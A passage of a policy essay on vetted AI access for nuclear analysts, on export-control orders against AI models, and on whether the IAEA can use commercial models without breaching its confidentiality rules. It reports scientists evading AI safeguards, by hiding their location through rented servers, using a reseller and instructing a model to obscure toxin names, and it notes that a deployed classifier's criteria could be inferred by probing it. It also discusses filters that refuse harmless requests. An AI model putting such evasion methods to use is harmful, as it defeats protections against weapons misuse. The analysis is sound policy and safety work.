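The United States faced this problem in the 1950s, when Congress opened atomic energy to private industry but companies could not do much of the work without information that was still secret. The government began issuing access permits, which let vetted companies and individuals see Restricted Data for civilian purposes. The current rules, *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (10 CFR Part 725), date from 1976 and have since been amended.

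An applicant states its business, its number of full-time employees, where it will use the data and why. A company also lists the names, addresses and citizenship of its directors and main officers, and discloses any foreign control. The other requirements are stricter for more sensitive information.

| Information requested | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| Confidential data on most civil subjects | a potential use in its business, trade or profession |
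| Secret data on most civil subjects | a need for it, explained by specific projects or services |
| A summary of the status and potential of enrichment processes | a need, the capacity to take part in enrichment or use centrifuges, freedom from foreign control, and an interest in joining a project |
| Enrichment plant and centrifuge technology | the same capacity and independence, plus a plan to take part in such a project or use centrifuges |
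| Top Secret data and data on weapons | not available under a permit |

Ellen's think tank could apply for some of the less sensitive data. It would probably not get the enrichment data most relevant to her work, because she wants to assess enrichment plants rather than build one. A firm that provides substantial professional services to a permit holder can also qualify, but that would not help someone who writes for the public. Dana could apply in her own name, because the rules provide for self-employed consultants. Bilal and Julio could not apply as individuals, because they are not US citizens.

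In return, permit holders pay for clearances and copies of documents, and they have each person who will see the data sign an agreement waiving certain claims against the government. The obligations are much heavier for enrichment data. The holder must send the Department of Energy quarterly reports on its technical results, let officials inspect its experimental equipment, license its inventions to the government at reasonable royalties, and keep the data from anyone the department has not approved. Access to the detailed enrichment technology costs $25,000.

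Even with the permit, each reader needs a clearance. The permit normally lasts two years. If the holder applies for renewal more than 30 days before it expires, it stays valid until the department decides.

An AI developer could copy several of these rules. Asking for a "potential use" at one level and a detailed "need" at the next keeps the paperwork in proportion to the risk. The renewal rule would stop an analyst from losing access because a reviewer was slow, and the provision for consultants shows that even a programme for secret information can accommodate freelancers. The ban on foreign applicants is a worse model, because it protects American secrets and the verified level described earlier would contain none.

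The permit rules also give applicants little protection. The department can refuse or revoke a permit whenever it decides that doing so is "in the public interest", and the rules provide no way to appeal.

### What a nationality rule did in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department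 sent it.

The order was aimed at foreigners and took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's cybersecurity restrictions. Analysts who relied on either model lost access too, although nuclear information was not the issue.

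Two weeks later, a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions had access, Reuters reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (Dey and Shepardson, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it the next day, after 19 days.

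The second letter in effect replaced a test of nationality with a test of employment. Under it, Bilal could have used Mythos 5 if an approved American company had hired him, but not at his Swedish university. Dana, an American with no employer, could not have used it. Applicants also could not find out what an organisation had to do to qualify. Hiru News reported that John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected that the selection had "little transparency" and gave the government too much power.

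The order's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department said in three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised. If its reading stands, the government could apply a similar rule to a nuclear tier without a new law.

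A nuclear tier would already hold users' identity documents, so a developer facing such an order could keep Ellen and Dana connected. But collecting passports would make it easier to exclude people by nationality, because the developer could no longer say it was unable to identify foreigners. Checking passports could also wrongly exclude some permanent residents, whom American export rules normally treat like citizens, because a foreign passport doesn't show that status.

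An institute with some foreign staff would have a further problem. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such an order can cover foreign employees who reach a model through a company's own software. If Ellen's think tank built a shared search tool on the verified level, it might have to lock out a Brazilian colleague or shut the tool down.

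### Approval customer by customer

The government influenced admission to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 less formally. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the model to approved partners before any wider release. This was the US government's first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

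The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The company did not disclose who the customers were. It called the arrangement temporary and did not want government-controlled access to become the norm, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

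The limits ended about two weeks later. A White House official then disputed that the government had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official added that companies alone decide when and to whom they release models, and cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing.

Both accounts can be accurate. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI may have had strong reasons to follow the feedback even without a legal duty to do so. This informality is a problem for applicants. If an official objected to Bilal's name and the company dropped it, Bilal would have no official decision to challenge, because the government could say the company had decided and the company could say it had followed advice.

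### Scientists who concealed their location and purpose

The best evidence against admitting anyone who shows a credible identity comes from biology, although these examples might suggest such a policy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists got around the company's controls while doing research that could support biological weapons, including the chikungunya grant application described earlier.

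In another case, a researcher in a region Anthropic does not serve spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher connected through rented servers in the United States, used an email address with a random username, and exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic says this researcher worked "in a credible institutional context". In a third case, a reseller with more than a dozen customers gave one of them access to Claude Opus 5, which drafted an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. In a fourth, a scientist redesigning toxins for a national research programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

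These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. A test based on employer or publications might well have admitted some of them. Credentials can show that a person is a virologist or a nuclear physicist, but peaceful and military programmes both employ such people.

Hiding one's location is weaker evidence of bad intent than hiding one's purpose. Anthropic blocks everyone in these regions, so a scientist there has to hide their location even to work on a vaccine. Deliberately vague progress reports are harder to explain by the block, though a scientist might also be protecting an unpublished result. A nuclear tier that excluded whole countries would likewise encourage honest analysts to hide their location, which would make a hidden location less useful as a warning sign.

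A test of purpose is also limited, because applicants may not know the real purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. Bilal could truthfully describe a detector for treaty inspections without knowing that a ministry wanted to use it to find out which fake warheads would pass inspection.

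One case from outside biology resembles nuclear analysis more closely. A user in China who led a three-person team collected public information on directed-energy weapons, which attack with beams such as microwaves. The user searched more than a dozen databases, ranked sources by credibility and traced who owned the suppliers. Ellen and her colleagues use the same methods, but this user's briefings went to senior Chinese leaders, and Anthropic assessed that the user wanted to reverse-engineer the weapon and find countermeasures. A reviewer who judges purpose has to consider whom the analysis serves, and an American company may judge that differently from a Pakistani or Brazilian one.

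Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding every such institution would mostly block harmless work, but admitting them all would let in the rest as well. The company concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biology capabilities only through trusted-user programmes that check accounts and institutions and keep records of use. Anthropic runs such a programme, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the cases do support keeping records, because a developer will learn more from what people do after admission than from the checks made beforehand.

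### Who could decide?

Nuclear analysts often contradict governments, including the ones most likely to vet them. In 2002 the US government said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security questioned the claim within weeks, and the IAEA later found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. If the institute had needed the US government's approval to use its best research tools, it would have had a reason to wait. Officials would not have needed to threaten it, because its analysts would have known that criticism could put the renewal of their access at risk.

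A government has information that nobody else has, such as intelligence that an institute is a front. It should be able to pass on specific warnings, which is a much smaller role than approving each applicant.

The developer is the obvious body for routine decisions, since it runs the accounts and can decide in days. But it has few nuclear specialists, and it has almost nothing to lose by rejecting an unusual applicant, while admitting the wrong one could be a disaster for the company. It also isn't fully independent of the government, as the June order shows. Some applicants may be critics of the developer, including people who write about its models.

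A professional body would know the field better. The closest candidate is probably the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a society for people who work on safeguards and related subjects. Its members could tell a serious verification thesis from a pretext. But they might know the applicant, compete with them for grants or work for a government laboratory, and they have no way to investigate a false identity. Perhaps none of them would know Dana, who came to the subject through satellite images.

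A panel drawn from several countries would be the hardest for one government to control, and Bilal would have more reason to accept its refusal. It could include retired inspectors, physicists and an investigator of illicit trade. The International Panel on Fissile Materials shows that specialists from rival countries can work together on nuclear estimates. They might agree less easily on which of their compatriots to trust, and if the panel had to reach consensus, each member could block applicants from the others' countries.

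An international panel also couldn't protect anyone from an American order, because the developer would have to obey the Commerce Department even if a British or Indian member objected. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the June suspension showed "how irrelevant most other countries have become to AI policy", as quoted in WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

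The best arrangement is probably to let the developer admit people under published criteria and have an international panel hear only appeals. If 1,000 people applied in a year, the developer refused 200 and a quarter of those appealed, the panel would have 50 cases, or about one a week.

### What an appeal would need

A rejected applicant first needs a specific reason. Julio can't do much with "Your application did not meet our requirements," but he would know to find a sponsor if the developer wrote "we could not confirm your current work." The developer could name the failed requirement and still withhold details that would help an impostor.

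The panel should see the application and the developer's reasons, but it should see the applicant's chats only if the applicant agrees. If an appeal required sharing chats, Dana might have to expose a confidential client to strangers from several countries. The panel's decision should bind the developer unless the law forbids admitting the applicant.

Objections based on secret intelligence are the hardest to handle fairly. The developer could at least tell Bilal that a government had objected, if the law allows, and publish each year how many objections it received and how many it followed. A high number would not prove abuse, but journalists and legislators could ask about it. Someone with a security clearance who had no part in the objection could also review the intelligence for the panel.

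In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Analysts could reasonably ask for the same kind of process from any developer that refuses or withdraws their access.

### The case for having no tier

Some people would reject any such tier as unfair. Nearly everything nuclear analysts work with is public, and a tier turns help with public information into a privilege. Each test also favours people who already have advantages, such as a well-known employer, an English-language publication record or a useful passport. If Ellen published an estimate made with tools that Bilal could not use, he would find it harder to check her work, and such estimates are credible largely because outsiders can check them.

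A tier might also make the ordinary service worse. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, while a small group of partners received the same model with fewer restrictions. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that blocking so broadly let it offer the model's other abilities to everyone. That is a reasonable trade, but a developer that can tell specialists to apply for access has less reason to narrow a filter that annoys them.

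Other people would object that a tier is too dangerous. If one in every 500 approved users is malicious or has lost control of the account, a tier with 400 users has about a 55% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.998^400). On this view, vetting would serve no purpose, because answers that would be dangerous in a malicious person's hands should be withheld from everyone and all other answers should be available to everyone.

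That argument is persuasive about weapon design, which the proposed tier therefore excludes, and about separative work, which needs no tier. It is less persuasive about searching thousands of trade records. One smuggler who tested his own companies this way could do some harm, but much less than a thousand smugglers could, so it still helps to reduce their number. The argument also assumes that danger depends only on the answer, but a developer can watch 400 known users far more closely than the general public.

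Without a tier, Dana and Julio would at least have the same access as everyone else, and neither would have to explain a career that doesn't fit the application form. Ellen would lose the most if the ordinary filters stayed as they were, because her employer and publications would have qualified her for the tier.

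## Can the IAEA use commercial AI models for safeguards?

The IAEA would qualify for almost any trusted-access tier, since AI companies would not doubt that it is a genuine safeguards organisation. But it might not be allowed to send them its information, much of which governments provided on the condition that the agency keep it secret.

### What the agency holds

IAEA analysts evaluate each state using what it declares, what the agency's own safeguards work finds, and all other information relevant to safeguards. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how analysts combine them. The last category includes both newspapers and tips from foreign governments, so the table lists these separately.

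| Information | Examples | Could an outside company process it? |
|---|---|---|
| State declarations | material inventories, plant designs | normally not without the state's consent |
| Inspection results | measurements, camera footage, laboratory findings | normally not |
| Open sources | scientific papers, news, trade databases, commercial satellite images | usually, if the licence allows it |
| Tips from other governments | intelligence about a suspected site | not without the consent of the government that supplied them |

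Analysts need to take some care even with open sources, because their questions can reveal what the agency is concerned about. Suppose an analyst pastes ten published papers from a university laboratory into a chatbot and asks whether the research could support reprocessing. The question reveals that the agency is worried about the laboratory, which only the agency knows. A month of such questions would show which sites interest the agency, and a government that saw the questions could empty a building before inspectors asked to visit.

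### What the confidentiality rules require

Article VII of the IAEA Statute forbids staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their duties. An inspector who pastes a plant description into a public chatbot has arguably disclosed it, even if no employee of the chatbot's provider reads it.

The same article forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency. A model that applies NNSA's indicators would not break this rule, because the indicators are instructions for a classifier, not for inspectors. But using them would give one member state some influence over which questions inspectors could get answered, which comes close to what the article forbids.

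The standard safeguards agreement goes further than the Statute. Its text, known as INFCIRC/153, appears in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under paragraph 5, the agency may not communicate what it learns while applying the agreement "to any State, organization or person", except to the Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their work. An AI company is an organisation and fits neither exception. The agency could argue that a contractor processing text on its behalf is only a tool, like a courier carrying a sealed envelope, but an ordinary AI service has to process readable text to answer a question about it.

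The agency does use outside help for one kind of confidential work. Its inspectors collect samples by wiping surfaces in nuclear plants, and it sends many of these to laboratories in member states under code numbers so that the technicians do not know which country a sample came from. Text is much harder to disguise. An analyst can replace "Natanz" with "Site A", but the plant's size, layout and history would still identify it.

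Paragraph 8 allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant design especially sensitive, it can ask inspectors to examine the documents on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna. In the United States, the NRC considers requests to keep information from being physically sent to the IAEA. To protect such secrets, Brazil used panels in 2004 to hide parts of the centrifuges at its Resende plant from inspectors, and the two sides took months to agree on what the inspectors could see. An AI model on a server in Vienna could not be used on information that has to stay in the state, so inspectors could use a model only if the state let them bring one into the plant on a laptop.

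The Model Additional Protocol, a 1997 IAEA text, gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. In return, Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect confidential information, including procedures for breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors approves this regime and reviews it periodically. A contract that sent confidential material to an AI company would therefore concern the Board, and any of its 35 member governments could ask who at the company can read the material and what happens if it leaks.

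Iran would probably ask about confidentiality if the IAEA used commercial AI models. In *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter circulated by the agency, Iran's ambassador complained that the press obtained confidential reports before Board meetings and that more than 1,000 people could read them on a restricted website. He also objected to reports that gave quantities of nuclear material by the gram, and he proposed a confidentiality commission like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Iran has an obvious interest in less detailed reporting, and outside analysts would lose much of their data if the agency agreed to it. But the complaint about leaks is fair, because journalists routinely obtain these reports early.

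Paragraph 6 of INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to "take full account of technological developments" in safeguards, so the agency cannot avoid AI just because the old methods are safer.

### What the agency already does with AI

The IAEA's workload gives it a practical reason to automate. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Parada and colleagues counted 556 images acquired in 2017, about a fifth as many.

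AI already helps IAEA staff review camera footage and find relevant open-source material, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarizes a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts. If 1,400 cameras each took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce about 200,000 pictures a day. If 1% of those showed unexpected movement, software that picked them out would leave about 2,000 for people to examine. A small image model can do this without discussing nuclear weapons, so refusals are not a problem.

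The agency has a tool that continuously collects open-source material from the web for analysts to review, tag and annotate. Parada and colleagues report that the agency has also built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Its library service, which is separate from safeguards, developed its own indexing tool, NADIA. This tool assigns subject terms from a list of more than 31,000, which experts used to do by hand (Bales 2025). These tools are narrow, and NADIA's design is older than today's large language models.

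The workshop summary recommends that the agency continue its current approach. It found that smaller, targeted models are often more reliable and easier to inspect than large general ones. It advised the agency to start with small projects, have staff check the output, and not let AI recommend safeguards conclusions. The participants met almost two years ago, and large models have improved a great deal since, so their comparison of performance may be out of date, but their concerns about transparency and information security still apply.

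For language models, the summary favours retrieval over retraining. A retrieval system works like this:

1. Software cuts the agency's documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
3. It adds those passages to the question and sends everything to the model.
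4. The model writes an answer with references to the original documents.

The analyst can check the references, and the agency can add or delete a document without retraining the model. Retrieval reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them. It also does not keep the documents secret, because the third step sends the passages to wherever the model runs. If the documents were in Vienna and the model in California, a few pages would go to California with every question.

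Keeping people in charge of conclusions is also difficult when software ranks the documents they read. If it ranks a revealing paper 4,000th, nobody will read it, and the analyst will reach a conclusion without the most important evidence. The agency could have staff read a random sample of low-ranked documents. If a sample of 300 contained nothing relevant, the share of relevant documents in the low-ranked group would probably be below 1%. But if that group held 100,000 documents, nearly 1,000 relevant ones could still be missed.

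### What laboratory trials add

Two projects at Argonne National Laboratory tested language models on safeguards tasks. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, the place-name test described earlier, found that the models showed promise for speeding up the work, but analysts still have to check the locations against authoritative map data. *LLM Generation of Online Courses from a Curated Set of Documents* used secure language models to draft training courses for NNSA's safeguards office. The drafts contained terminology errors and left out some material, so the team recommends that specialists review them.

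Terminology errors matter because safeguards reports depend on exact wording. If a model changed "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" to "concluded that there has been diversion" in a report, the agency would be accusing a state of diversion it had not found.

The Oak Ridge review reports no trial of its own. It considers analysing satellite images and managing open-source documents two of the more achievable near-term uses, but warns that the IAEA has few labelled images of secret nuclear sites to train on. It also warns that a government could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own work or to incriminate a rival. Governments altered images before AI existed. A Swedish state agency once edited artificial trees and fields over a government headquarters in aerial photographs.

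The IAEA made AI one of the subjects of its safeguards symposium in November 2026, which about 1,000 people attended. The agency's *Scientific Programme* lists AI deployment under innovation and the oversight of AI tools throughout their life under resilience. It also names AI among technologies that could undermine safeguards. Commercial firms have a role in the agency's AI work, at least with unclassified information. The IAEA has signed an arrangement with Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, to make such information easier to search, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

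### The Palantir dispute

States also want to be sure that the agency's findings are its own. Weeks after the strikes on Iran, *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon* (Klarenberg, 2025), a polemical article on the website The Cradle, claimed that a Palantir software tool it called MOSAIC was deeply embedded in the agency's inspections. Palantir is an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services.

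The article gets the name wrong. MOSAIC was the agency's own project to modernise its safeguards computer systems, which it finished in 2018. But Bloomberg reported that year that Palantir's software was part of the new system, so the claim had some basis.

Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman complained more broadly that remarks by Grossi, the agency's director general, had paved the way for the attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran says IAEA chief must avoid 'unfounded remarks' on peaceful nuclear program* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that Grossi has called claims tied to the attacks "lies" and pointed out that the bombed sites were publicly known.

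Grossi answered a question about Palantir at the United Nations in late October 2025. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting, quotes him rejecting the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform". He said AI helps staff filter and order material such as scientific publications, but inspectors draw the conclusions.

The IAEA's case against Iran supports him. On 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli strikes began, the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The finding relied heavily on traces of uranium that inspectors had collected at undeclared sites years earlier, and on Iran's failure to explain them. Software might have helped inspectors to organise the file, but not to collect the samples.

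In that summary, he denied that software replaces inspections but did not deny that the agency uses Palantir's products. He also did not say whether the company, or the US government through it, could see any of the data. His reply has become less reassuring since inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. That same week, Grossi said that Iran did not seem to be enriching uranium but that the agency had detected renewed movement at its nuclear sites (Amiri, 2025, *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*). When inspectors cannot visit, such judgements depend more on satellite images and on whatever software sorts them.

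Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, hopes that technical uses of AI, such as safeguards, could lead to limited cooperation in NPT review meetings. That may work for tools that every state can examine, but the Palantir dispute suggests that a technical tool becomes political as soon as a company from one state supplies it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* lists sovereignty concerns and commercial secrecy among the reasons promising algorithms may go unused for years.

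### The court and its software supplier

The International Criminal Court has had a more direct dispute over American software. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

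Microsoft disputes part of this account. It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. It is therefore unclear whether the company or the court decided to disconnect the official. Later that year, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned organisation.

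The United States has less reason to cut off the IAEA than the court, which it never joined, because it helped found the agency and is its largest funder. However, the agency could still lose access to a model without anyone intending to harm it. The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models arose from a dispute about computer security, but it would have stopped the work of an inspector who relied on them as completely as a sanction.

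### Four ways to run a model

The agency could use a language model in four ways. The ratings below are judgements.

| Arrangement | Secrecy | Capability | Exposure to one state's orders | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | poor | best | high | the developer's usual ones |
| Contract with no retention | fair | close to the best | high | mostly the same |
| Dedicated cloud | good | good | medium to high | partly negotiable |
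| The agency's own machines | best | lower | low | the agency can change them |

A public AI service is suitable for translating a published speech or explaining an article, provided that the question itself reveals nothing sensitive, but not for handling any information the IAEA learned in confidence.

Under a no-retention contract, the AI company deletes the text after answering, so a thief or court cannot obtain old conversations later. But the company's computers still process every document, which means the agency would be communicating the contents to an outside organisation. A government could also order the company to start keeping the text, perhaps without telling the agency.

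In a dedicated cloud, the agency would rent servers that no other customer uses and control who can connect to them. The developer would supply the model but would not need to see the questions. The cloud company would still have to obey its own government. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that American providers control, even if the servers are in Austria. The agency could object that its legal immunities protect its documents, but the provider would receive the order first and might have to disobey either the American authorities or the agency. Using a European provider would reduce the exposure to American demands but increase the exposure to demands from a European government.

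Running an open-weight model in Vienna is the IAEA's best option for confidential material. Once the agency has downloaded the files, no company or government can switch the model off remotely. The main costs are equipment and staff. A model with 120 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single server chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs at least 13 such chips just to hold the parameters. The agency could afford either, but its budget also has to pay for inspectors. Open-weight models also usually perform worse than the best commercial ones.

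The agency could also retrain the model to answer questions about enrichment or missing material, which customers of a public service cannot do. Retraining it would not give the agency's staff dangerous new knowledge, since some already work with plant designs that no commercial model should reveal.

A local model would only partly resolve the sovereignty problem. The strongest open-weight models come from a few countries, and Iran might distrust an American model as much as the United States would distrust a Chinese one. Disconnecting the server from the internet stops leaks but does not reveal whether the developer trained the model to play down certain countries' programmes. The agency could run models from two countries on the same documents and have analysts examine the disagreements. If each model missed 10% of the relevant papers, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss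 only 1%. In practice, they would miss more of the same papers than that, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

### Why vetted access conflicts with secrecy

The agency might still want a dedicated cloud or a contract, because it could get a better model that way, perhaps with fewer restrictions through a trusted-access tier. Such tiers depend on the developer monitoring what approved users do.

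Suppose an IAEA analyst uploads an inspector's notes on a Brazilian enrichment plant and asks the model why the plant's output has fallen. If the developer's classifier flags the conversation and an employee reviews it, that employee reads information the agency promised Brazil not to communicate to any person. Without that review, the developer cannot tell whether the user is the analyst or someone who has stolen the analyst's account. A shorter retention period would not help, since a single reading breaks the promise.

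The agency could ask each state for consent, but it has safeguards agreements with most of the world's states. Some governments would refuse, and the agency would then analyse some states with better tools than others. A state that refused for honest commercial reasons might also seem to be hiding something.

It would be better for the IAEA, rather than the developer, to review its staff's conversations with the model. The logs would stay in Vienna, where a security officer would read the flagged conversations. The developer would receive only totals, such as the monthly number of flags and how many led to an investigation. The developer would have to trust the agency's reviewers, and IAEA staff come from many countries, including some whose governments might want help with a weapons programme. But the agency already takes this risk with the plant designs in its files. If the model refused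 to help any user with weapon design or centrifuge engineering, a dishonest inspector would gain much less from it than from those files.

A developer might worry that every defence ministry would ask for the same terms as the IAEA, but it could reasonably refuse most of them. The IAEA has public confidentiality rules and procedures for breaches, and it answers to a Board on which rival governments sit, a combination few other customers can offer.

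The classifier would be harder to accommodate. To keep the text in Vienna, the developer would have to install the classifier there too, and staff with enough access could work out NNSA's confidential criteria by trying thousands of questions. The developer might therefore have to supply the model without the classifier and rely on the model's trained refusals, which are less precise. NNSA would have to decide whether giving inspectors a less restricted model is worse than exposing its criteria.

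### National authorities with fewer means

Every state with a safeguards agreement needs a national authority to keep accounts of its nuclear material and report to the IAEA. Some of these authorities have ample resources. The United Arab Emirates' regulator, for example, described its digital accounting systems at the November symposium, according to WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026). In a country with one research reactor, the authority may be two or three people who also have other duties.

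Paragraph 5 binds only the IAEA, not the state, so a national authority can send its own country's data to an AI company if national law and its agreements with plant operators allow it. Doing so would be careless if the same government insists that the IAEA keep the data secret. It could also help a foreign intelligence service or a thief learn where the nuclear material is.

Small authorities can often avoid the problem because the method is public and only the numbers are confidential. Their basic calculation is the amount of "material unaccounted for":

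opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An official can ask a public model to explain nuclear material accounting with invented figures, then enter the real ones in an in-house spreadsheet. For example, a plant that starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg, ships 380 kg and ends with 1,012 kg has 8 kg unaccounted for. That difference is unremarkable if the plant's measurements are uncertain by 10 kg. If they are uncertain by 2 kg, someone has to find out whether the uranium is stuck in the pipes, recorded incorrectly or gone.

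Refusals would hurt a national safeguards official more than an IAEA analyst in Vienna. A model may refuse to explain how an employee might hide a theft of nuclear material in the accounts. The analyst can ask a colleague who has seen such cases, but the official may be the only safeguards specialist in the country.

The IAEA could help national authorities by testing a small open-weight model for their safeguards work and distributing it with instructions and public training documents for it to search. The agency already runs a programme to strengthen these authorities, COMPASS, which has completed its first regular cycle, according to Xinhua. A model that runs on a good laptop would be less capable than a commercial one, but it could check a report for inconsistencies before the authority sent it to the IAEA. Regional bodies could run larger models. Brazil and Argentina already have a joint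 agency that inspects their nuclear material, and a server there would raise fewer sovereignty concerns for either country than one in California.
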